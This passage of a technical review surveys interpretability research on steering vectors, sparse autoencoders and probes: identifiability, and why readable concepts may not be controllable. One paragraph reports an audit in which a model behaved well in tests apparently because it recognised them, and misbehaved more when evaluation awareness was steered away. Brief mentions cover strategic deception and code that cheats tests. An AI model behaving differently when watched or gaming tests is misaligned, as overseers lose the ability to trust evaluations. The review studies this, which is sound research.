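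The experiments, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, measured how well the learned latents correlate with labelled concepts, with 1 as a perfect match. These are the results on Gemma:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Large pretrained SAE | Linear probe (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Two concepts changing together or apart | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
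| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's gain is clearest on correlated concepts, as the theory predicts. But no pair in that dataset changes more than one concept, so the data meets the crucial assumption by design. For refusal, the method is barely better than an ordinary SAE, and both are much worse than a probe trained on labels.

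The evidence on steering is more mixed. The researchers mostly judged a vector by its cosine similarity to the true difference between activations, not by the text the model wrote. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, transferred to words for household objects, while vectors from ordinary SAEs transferred no better than simple baselines. In a test with generated text, their vector made the model switch to female pronouns at a lower strength than an SAE vector did. They used gender labels to find the decoder column for that test, so matching a vector to a concept still involved supervision.

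The theorem assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are changing concepts. With more latents, the match with the concepts fell substantially, but the steering vectors became more accurate. This result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that identification makes steering work. The theorem also limits the number of active latents, whereas the training limits the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise but isn't covered by the proof. Hewitt's trained vectors are also a reason to question the theorem's first assumption, linearity.

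### When different vectors have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering experiments by themselves can never single out a direction. Let o be the model's logits and J the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. For small α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If Jn = 0, then n lies in the null space of J, and

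J(v + n) = Jv

so v and v + n have the same first-order effect. Any multiple of n would do as well, which gives infinitely many vectors that look alike from the outside.

How much follows from this depends on how far the approximation holds. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the log-odds that the model agrees with the user are

m = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

On a prompt with activation (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 1) and the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1). The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) differ only by such multiples. The table gives their effect on m per unit of strength, for tiny steps on this prompt, for a full step with α = 1, and for tiny steps on a second prompt with activation (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 2):

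| Vector | First prompt, tiny steps | First prompt, α = 1 | Second prompt, tiny steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| (3, −2) | +1 | −5 | −1 |

On the first prompt, the three vectors have indistinguishable effects when the steps are tiny. With a full step, the third vector differs from the other two because it makes the model disagree. On the second prompt, all three vectors have different effects.

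The general proof has the same limitation. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same output on every prompt and at every strength, but the null-space argument covers one prompt at a time and only to first order. To extend it to every prompt, n would have to lie in the null space for each one, and such a vector may not exist. Even for one prompt, J may have no null space, because it has tens of thousands of rows, one per token, and only a few thousand columns, one per dimension. Many directions may change the logits only slightly, but that is a weaker claim. The argument is much stronger when the researcher measures a single score, such as formality, because J then has one row and every direction perpendicular to it leaves the score unchanged to first order.

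Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a difference in means v from 50 contrast pairs, added a random direction perpendicular to v, and compared how classifiers scored the text with and without the addition. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

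But a random perpendicular direction isn't a direction in the null space. Adding a true null-space vector would leave the logits unchanged, whereas in a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved them 54% to 105% as far as v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this shift is smaller than the distance between the logits under v and those under an unrelated random vector of the same length. Geometry alone predicts most of that gap. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so in a network that responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the first distance to the second would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 on Qwen. On Llama they were between 0.47 and 0.68, so geometry doesn't explain the whole gap there.

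The small differences in the classifier scores are also hard to interpret, because they are between two steered models. If neither vector changes a trait much, the scores will be similar even if the vectors point in different directions. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the differences were larger, reaching about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts like those used to compute the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

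Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from the activations of 200 prompts, which varied noticeably in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, so most of the space would show no variation in any model. The output can also be sensitive to a direction along which the activations vary little. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that their estimate matches the null space of J.

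Their conclusion that behaviour doesn't determine a unique direction is still plausible. Other experiments support it better, including those with refusal vectors trained on single examples and those with vectors that Braun and colleagues built from different kinds of prompt.

If two vectors have the same effect on every input, the choice between them doesn't matter in practice, though it may matter for a theory of the model. The danger is when two vectors have the same effect on the test prompts but different effects in use, like (1, 0) and (3, −2) in the example. An unidentified vector may therefore be safe to use or may fail, and the proof doesn't distinguish these cases.

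### The pragmatic reply

Someone who only wants control can accept all of this without changing their method. If ten directions make a model more honest under the conditions of use, they only need to find one. The success of Shone and Dunlap's untrained neuron vectors suggests that such directions aren't scarce.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) turn this attitude into a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind used to aim at reverse-engineering networks completely. It now measures progress by *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly yet. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and using complicated ones only when those fail.

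The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs, which researchers had hoped would provide cleaner directions, did no better than this ordinary vector.

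The audit is a less clear example of control without identification than it seems. The 8% figure is evidence of how the model behaves outside tests only if the vector changed the model's recognition of tests and didn't directly change its willingness to misbehave. A researcher who only wanted fewer misaligned answers could ignore this distinction, but an auditor has to know which of these variables the vector alters in order to interpret the result.

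Both sides also cite the same failure. Nanda and colleagues had predicted that probes on SAE features would hold up better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. They concluded that SAEs deserved less of the field's effort, and that they had learned more from proxy tasks than from months of improving reconstruction error. Joshi and colleagues see the result as a failure of identification, because the training data never determined which features should generalise. They add that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the proxy and fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recognise this danger, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They propose to keep looking for flaws in the proxy and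 to test on other distributions.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved.

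The urgency that Lindsey describes is a reason to prioritise methods that exist today, but it doesn't show that identifying causal variables is unnecessary. Which factor in the context drove a model's decision is a causal question about a single case, and a wrong answer could lead developers to fix the wrong thing, which is more harmful when the problem is urgent.

### What would decide between the views

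Joshi and colleagues claim that identifiability makes failures predictable, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this by predicting failures before they happen. The test would need several versions of a contrast dataset, with two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, changing together in none of the pairs, some of them, or all of them. One researcher would compute steering vectors from each version by several methods, then use the identifiability conditions to predict which vectors will change the topic on new kinds of text. A second researcher, with the same budget, would make predictions from ordinary steering tests on a varied set of prompts. The conditions are worth checking if they predict failures that the steering tests miss. Otherwise, the pragmatists are right about this use of steering, regardless of what the vectors represent.

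An experiment that takes less work could use existing vectors. A researcher would collect many different vectors that stop refusals equally well on one set of requests, then test them in other languages, in long conversations and on requests disguised as fiction. If the pragmatic view is right, most will keep working, or at least a second round of testing will quickly weed out those that don't. But if their results vary widely, and the results of those that pass the second round vary widely again in the third, then passing tests is not good evidence of control, and the researcher would need to know what distinguishes the vectors that keep working from the rest.

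## Whether a concept that can be read from activations can be controlled there

An accurate probe gives easy-to-get evidence about where to steer, and the four views differ on how strong that evidence is. Researchers can settle this experimentally for one concept at a time by finding the concept with a probe, changing the activation along the resulting direction, and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

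### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues published an early test of this kind, amnesic probing, in 2021. They took a property that a probe could predict from a model's activations, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the directions that the probe relied on. Then they measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The drop in performance didn't necessarily match the probe's accuracy, so removing an easily predicted property could make little difference.

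To remove a direction, the researcher projects it out. If u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then

h → h − (u·h)u

One pass often leaves some of the property behind. Take the earlier example in which the activation is (c + n, n), where c is deference and n is a chatty tone, and the probe's weights are (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves

(n + c/2, n + c/2)

and a new probe can still partly predict deference from this. Projecting out the new probe's direction, (1, 1), leaves (0, 0). The deference has gone, but so has the tone, and if the model now behaves differently, either loss could be the reason. Canby and colleagues analysed this tension between complete and selective removal in 2025. In the example there is a way out, which is to measure the deference with the probe, as x₁ − x₂, and subtract that amount along the difference in means, (1, 0). This leaves (n,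 n), but it works only because tone varies independently of deference here.

Researchers can also study this question with gradients, without removing the concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 linguistic concepts at 19 points during the pretraining of two Pythia models. At each point they measured how much of the gradient of the next-token loss fell within the probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a probe trained on random labels. Probe performance usually kept rising, but for six of the concepts in the larger model, including parts of speech and named entities, the gradient measure peaked early and then declined, although it stayed positive. A concept can therefore become easier to read while the model's predictions become relatively less sensitive to it.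 The gradient describes only small changes, so this doesn't show the effect of removing the concept entirely.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a single probe matter to the model. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct reads a factual statement, along with an instruction to answer deceptively, and replies True or False. Using a method that Bürger and colleagues published in 2024, the researchers found a direction in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

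They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. The probe ranking uses

|w · dᵢ|

where w is the truth direction and dᵢ the decoder direction of feature i, so it measures how closely the two align. The sensitivity ranking uses the average size of

∂m/∂fᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's activation and m is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Chance would give less than one, so the overlap is real, but it stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

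To find out which features affect the answer, the researchers subtracted each chosen feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Equally large sets from the probe ranking alone flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The model still answered True or False every time, so the flips weren't a side effect of broken output. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones.

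The truth direction itself was causally effective from the start, since projecting it out flipped 18.1% of answers. So the experiment doesn't show that the model ignores what the probe detects. It shows that a feature's alignment with an effective direction is a poor guide to that feature's own effect. A comparison of sets of 16 features helps to explain why:

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
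|---|---|---|
| Features that best reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the sensitivity ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The set in the first row came from training a mask to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible. This accounts for both each feature's alignment and how strongly it fires. A feature with an alignment of 1 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 5 adds 1. Training the mask used no information about the model's answers, but the resulting set flipped more of them than the shared set, which was chosen using that information. The best selection was correlational, although the paper's title suggests that correlational selection did worse.

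The shared features are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the 16 shared features recover two thirds of the truth direction's effect. But removing them shifted the probe's score by only 0.05, whereas projecting out the whole direction removes everything the probe measures, so much of their influence probably acts through other directions. Removing them also didn't make the model more honest. It changed the model's answers on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

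These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE. The researchers also tried the method on a Qwen3-8B probe for code that cheats its tests. The method failed because the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing SAE features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations.

### Concepts that steering barely moved

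People tend to take more risk after losing money on paper, but less once they have closed the account and realised the loss. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tests for this realization effect in language models. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts, each with one open and one settled outcome, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt on held-out examples, including a set that another model had written.

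They then steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk between 1 and 5. The median change in both the wager and the risk level was zero at every strength they tried. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered. Each comparison left out about a quarter of the 648 prompts because the model didn't give usable numbers.

A purely correlational analysis would have been misleading here. Prompts further along the direction were associated with larger wagers, by 84 francs per standard deviation. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for prompt properties such as topic and the amount of money involved, the difference fell to 5 francs, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

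Their null result has more than one possible explanation, though. When they asked the model to classify each situation as paper or realised, steering raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near 52%. A vector that hardly changes the model's judgement about the concept is unlikely to change its bets. The models also didn't reproduce the human pattern when only the prompt changed. A failure to steer is most informative when changing the prompt does change the behaviour, because then some activation must carry the effect.

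In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied whether a model follows a mistake in its own written reasoning. They inserted an error into one step of a correct solution by Gemma-2-9B-IT and had the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. A nonlinear probe in layer 28 predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow the error. The model avoided the error 72% of the time in the full dataset, so the probe improves on a constant guess by less than its accuracy suggests.

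Jia and Mu steered the model with the direction of a linear probe in layer 21. Over 11,556 generations, adding multiples of this direction had no more effect than adding random directions. Steering changed none of 726 continuations in which the model had ignored the error. Using eight directions at once worked better. At the highest strength, 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error (24.6%) no longer did, compared with at most 5% for any single direction. With so few cases, the true rate for eight directions could plausibly be between 15% and 37%.

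A very small model allows a more exhaustive search. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle. In one example, the model has to make 425 from the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. If it multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, it can no longer reach the target and has to backtrack. Multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 solves the puzzle. A computer can check every intermediate state, so the labels for whether the target is still reachable are exact.

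Early in the solution, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then steered the model with probe weights, with differences in means, and with vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, token position and strength. In their tests on attention heads, no setting fixed more than 5 of 256 answers. The difference in means fixed 5 and broke 4, the trained vector fixed 5 and broke 3, and steering all 22 heads with probe weights fixed 3 and broke 7. Steering more frequently mostly broke more answers.

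The failure of the trained vectors matters most in this result, because training had fitted them to the desired output. A probe's weights may fail to steer because they are a filter, but here the pattern failed as well. Steering still changed how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked.

### A concept that steering did move

The language a model writes in can be read from its activations and controlled there. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) shows this in seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. The calibration data were 10,000 to 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. In each layer, Srivastav computed the first 150 principal components of the activations and kept the one that best separated the languages.

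In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese raised the proportion of Chinese characters to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English lowered the proportion to 0.001, compared with 0.866 for the random vector and 0.890 without steering. Steering also worked between English and Spanish and between Chinese and Spanish, though the best layers varied with the model and the pair of languages. When Srivastav matched the size of the change in Qwen, the success rate for steering towards Chinese was 11% with a contrastive vector and 24.5% with the principal component.

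Steering had to be moderate to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact. On 200 easy science questions, moderate steering made Qwen reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Much of the loss came from answers in an unusable format, and 92.5% of the usable answers were correct. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no usable answers.

Decodability also could not have predicted which direction of steering would be easier. A probe separates English from Chinese equally well whichever language is the target, but steering was easier towards English in all eight settings that involved it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of generations across all layers and strengths switched successfully to English, and only 6.6% to Chinese.

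Projecting the language component out of Qwen's early and middle layers left its Chinese output almost unchanged, while adding the vector at layers across much of the network could turn the output English. Removal had its largest effect in the last layer, where it cut the proportion of Chinese characters from 0.89 to 0.18. Amnesic probing in the middle layers would have suggested that the model doesn't need this direction. That may be true, because later layers can presumably recover the language from elsewhere, but it doesn't reliably show whether the direction can be used for control.

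### What might separate the cases

How accurately a concept can be read from activations doesn't seem to predict whether it can be steered. ChainSearch had excellent probes but no useful steering vectors. Model size is not an obvious explanation either, since steering changed the output language in a model with about a billion parameters, while steering along the error-following direction had no effect in one with nine billion.

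A more promising explanation is that the concepts describe different kinds of things. Output language is a property of the text that the model is about to write, and the same setting can make sense for any prompt. The same is true of refusal and of verse, which other researchers have steered successfully. "This reasoning is correct", by contrast, describes how the model's current state relates to a particular problem. A vector that means "on the right track" contains no information about whether to multiply 6 by 75 or 10 by 50. Adding it may change the model's internal indicator of correctness without improving its reasoning. Consistent with this, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that directions built separately for each question raised accuracy a great deal, but the average of those directions didn't.

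The distance between the steered concept and the measured behaviour may also matter. Srivastav steered language and measured it directly, whereas Walsh and Barkett steered a description of the situation and measured a bet that might depend on it. Their vector had to change how the model represented the situation, and that change had to affect the bet.

A direction may also fail because the probe has learned something other than its label. Jia and Mu found that the model followed 4% of inserted errors in school mathematics problems and 41% in hard reasoning tasks. Difficulty accounted for nearly 99% of the variation that their statistical model could explain. A probe could score well by detecting how hard the problem is, and making an activation look like that of an easier problem wouldn't help the model solve it. This is a guess about their probe, but their labels did prove to be a weakness.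 Their probe for all three outcomes scored 99.9% with labels from simple keyword rules, and 75% after a language model relabelled the data.

Accuracy can't reveal such a problem. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof. Let T be the concept and N a nuisance that correlates with it, both 0 or 1, and compare the scores

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

Every example with T = 1 scores at least 1 under s₂, and every example with T = 0 scores at most 0.5, so s₂, like the other score, has an AUROC of 1. Changing N alone changes s₂ but not the other score.

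Klein then measured how often this happens with real probes on Qwen2.5-7B, using restaurant reviews in which opinions of the food and the service usually agreed. Probes that detected opinions of the service equally well differed widely in their response to food. Rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. Training on data in which the two opinions varied independently removed much of the effect. Klein edited the input text rather than steering the model, so the result shows what a probe measures, not what its direction would control. Still, a direction that mixes service with food is a poor starting point for controlling either.

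None of these explanations has been properly tested, because the four steering experiments use different models, vectors and measures of success. A researcher could test the explanations on one model with, say, 20 concepts that probes detect equally well. Half would be properties of the text to be written, such as its language or tone, and half would be facts about the situation or the outcome. If the first explanation is right, the same method should produce useful vectors for most of the text properties and few of the facts.

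### What activates a feature and what it changes

The gap between reading and controlling also appears in single SAE features. Researchers usually label a feature from the text that activates it most, which shows what it detects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) also examines which tokens the feature promotes. It uses a technique known as the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's final matrix, and lists the 20 tokens promoted most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list.

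For the *output score*, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They take the token from the list that now ranks highest among possible next tokens, and compute

(1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The score is this quantity minus its value without the amplification. Gemma-2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the term in brackets is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability, and the output score is nearly the same as the probability that the feature gives to its own favourite token. It takes one forward pass per feature.

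Two features from Gemma show the difference. One in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and its list consists of forms of that word, which gives it an input score of 0.82. Its output score is almost zero. Steering hard with it makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

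High input scores occur mainly in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Features in the layers between tend to score low on both, and few features anywhere score high on both. Without filtering, 20 tokens of steered text contained an average of 0.5–0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to 1.1–1.4. The filter also raised the average within the late layers, which was about 0.8 without it. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count the same tokens.

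The results on AxBench are more independent. These are scores for Gemma-2-9B, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues attribute a two- to threefold improvement to filtering. But their features scored higher than the original ones even without a filter, presumably because of other differences in how they steered. The filter itself nearly doubled the score at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31. Each concept in the benchmark comes from one feature, so dropping a feature seems to drop its concept from the average, while LoRA was scored on every concept. The result shows that the output score can identify features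 that steer well, but not that a researcher will find such a feature for a particular concept. Jørgensen and Hansen, who matched features to topics, got little benefit from a similar filter.

Other statistical rankings of features have the same problem. *CorrSteer* found that steering with more of the top-ranked features stopped helping after a point, before it used interventions to discard some of them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar limit with every method tested. It also reports that replacing half of the top features with random ones from slightly further down the list sometimes improved the results.

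Single neurons have had a bad reputation because many of them fire on unrelated inputs. The neuron vectors that Shone and Dunlap used for steering are based on what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). Judged only by the inputs that activate it, the neuron looks incoherent, and an automatic description of those inputs doesn't mention the name.

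In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons matched trained methods at steering, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labelled data apparently helped more with recognising a concept than with producing it.

Steering a neuron can have an effect that reveals little about what the neuron normally does, especially if the push is strong. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* catalogues the results of pushing each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and down and asking "Who are you?". A language model classified 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, as claims to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made the model say it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were up to 1.25 times as long as a typical activation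 at the neuron's layer, which is far outside normal operation. It seems unlikely that the normal function of thousands of neurons is to give Qwen a new identity.

A feature's effect on the output can also depend on the prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, examined two features in one of Anthropic's models that both fire on the word "green" and promote tokens related to green. When they asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature feeds into later features for colour codes in software, and when they asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue. Someone who tested only the question about grass would have concluded that the second feature could be read but not used for control.

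Goel and colleagues then tested whether these connections to later features help predict which feature will steer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the right feature's average rank was 0.457 when Opus saw only the text that activates each feature. Adding the tokens each feature promotes barely helped (0.446). Adding the connections as well improved the rank to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the 0.457 result suggests that the text that activates similar-looking features is almost no help in predicting which one will change the answer.

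## What a successful steering vector controls, and what else it changes

A steering vector can raise a score without controlling the concept it is named after. Suppose a researcher builds a vector from multiple-choice questions about honesty, and adding it makes the model choose the honest option more often. The vector might make the model more honest, or it might make the model favour the letter that marked the honest option in those questions. If the same letter marks the honest option in the test questions, either change would raise the score.

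### Why answer letters matter even in balanced data

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they computed the slope of the logit difference with respect to steering strength. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended. It varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

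The options were randomised, so the desired answer was A as often as B, but the letter still often predicted how well steering worked. Steering worked better when the desired answer was B in a dataset on whether a model accepts correction, and when it was A in a dataset on whether a model knows it is a language model. In many datasets, steering towards "Yes" was also easier than steering towards "No".

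A simple formula shows why randomising doesn't prevent this. Let the effect of steering on a question be

effect = a + bz

where z is +1 if the desired answer is A and −1 if it is B. With random letters, z averages zero and the average effect is a. If a = 1 and b = 2, steering shifts the logit difference by +3 when the answer is A and by −1 when it is B. The average of +1 looks fine, but half of the questions move the wrong way. Randomising keeps the letter out of the vector, but the later layers can still respond to the vector differently depending on which letter is the right one. In some datasets the letters and the yes/no wording explained much of the variation between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

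Tan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors still worked when a system prompt or user message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones too, though less well, especially on Qwen. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that researchers could therefore screen vectors with little effort by testing them in a small set of contexts. But the vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both kinds of prompt. According to Braun and colleagues, they transferred best when the model already showed the target behaviour, which is when people need steering least.

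### What happens when the letters change places

In *Tan and colleagues'* experiment the letters were random, so the vector itself couldn't favour one.

Many researchers build a vector from data in which each option always has the same letter, then test it in the same format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this case, called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation.

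Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in a situation as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. The model reads the situation and answers a multiple-choice question, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. To make a vector that steers from taboo to expected, the researchers average the activations just before the answer over expected situations and subtract the average over taboo ones. They do the same for the other two pairs of labels. Since C always means "expected" in this data, the vector could represent either the letter or the meaning.

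The researchers then freeze the vector, the layer and the strength, and reassign the letters on new situations. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If Δs(A) is the change that steering makes to the log-probability of answering A, then

meaning effect = Δs(A) − Δs(B)

old-letter effect = Δs(C) − Δs(A)

The meaning effect compares the letters that now stand for expected and taboo. The old-letter effect compares the letters that stood for them when the researchers computed the vector. From each effect they subtract the corresponding effect of random vectors of the same length. These are the averages over three pairs of labels and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

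| Meaning of A, B, C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the third row, steering pushes the model towards the old letter by 3.07 and away from the intended meaning by 0.97. Someone who tested only the original format would have seen a gain of 4.63 and no sign of a problem.

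We can also roughly estimate from the table that four fifths of the gain in the original format comes from the letters and one fifth from the meaning. Each label gets each letter equally often, so if steering changed each letter's score by a fixed amount, whatever the letter stood for, the meaning effects in the six rows would average zero. They average 1.02. If the effect of steering depended only on meaning, the old-letter effects would average zero, but they average 3.60. The two averages add up to about 4.6, the gain in the original format.

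In this experiment each letter always appeared in the same row of the list, so an apparent effect of the letter could have been an effect of the row. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, steering followed the symbol's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) more than its row, though the effect was much weaker with the new symbols. On Mistral it was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. Averaged over all these formats, the effect of sequence was larger than the effect of meaning in three models. In Qwen, the effect of meaning was larger, at 2.20 against 1.55 for sequence.

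To find the part of the vector responsible, the researchers computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits with respect to the activation, over many prompts. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of the gradients' squared length. They split the vector into a component within these directions and a remainder:

v = v∥ + v⊥

The component v∥ has 15.4% of v's squared norm, so if v has length 10, v∥ has length 3.9 and v⊥ has length 9.2. But v∥ alone kept 96.3% of the old-letter effect, and v⊥ alone kept 1.0%.

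Most of the vector's length therefore contributes almost nothing to the effect. Adding the remainder hardly moved the answers towards the right meaning either, so this result doesn't show that the remainder contains a clean vector for the concept. The split also partly results from how the researchers chose the directions. Every answer in this test is a letter, and small steps outside those directions barely change the letters' scores, whatever the steps represent.

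### Where steering followed meaning

The main experiment steered each model about three quarters of the way through its layers. Gao and colleagues also compared depths, using vectors of equal length. Steering halfway through followed meaning slightly more than letters, while steering at the three later depths mainly followed letters. CAA often uses earlier layers (Tan and colleagues steered Llama at layer 13 of 32), so the main result may overstate the problem in ordinary use.

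Depth may also help explain the clearest exception. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the meaning effect was positive after all five reassignments and always larger than the old-letter effect. With A for bad, B for good and C for ok, for example, the changes in probability were 0.196 for meaning and 0.102 for the old letter. For three of the four models, the researchers steered at middle layers on this task. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they used the same late layers as on NormBank, and the old-letter effect was again larger on average. The tasks differ in other ways too, so separating the effect of the layer from that of the subject matter would require a test at matched depths.

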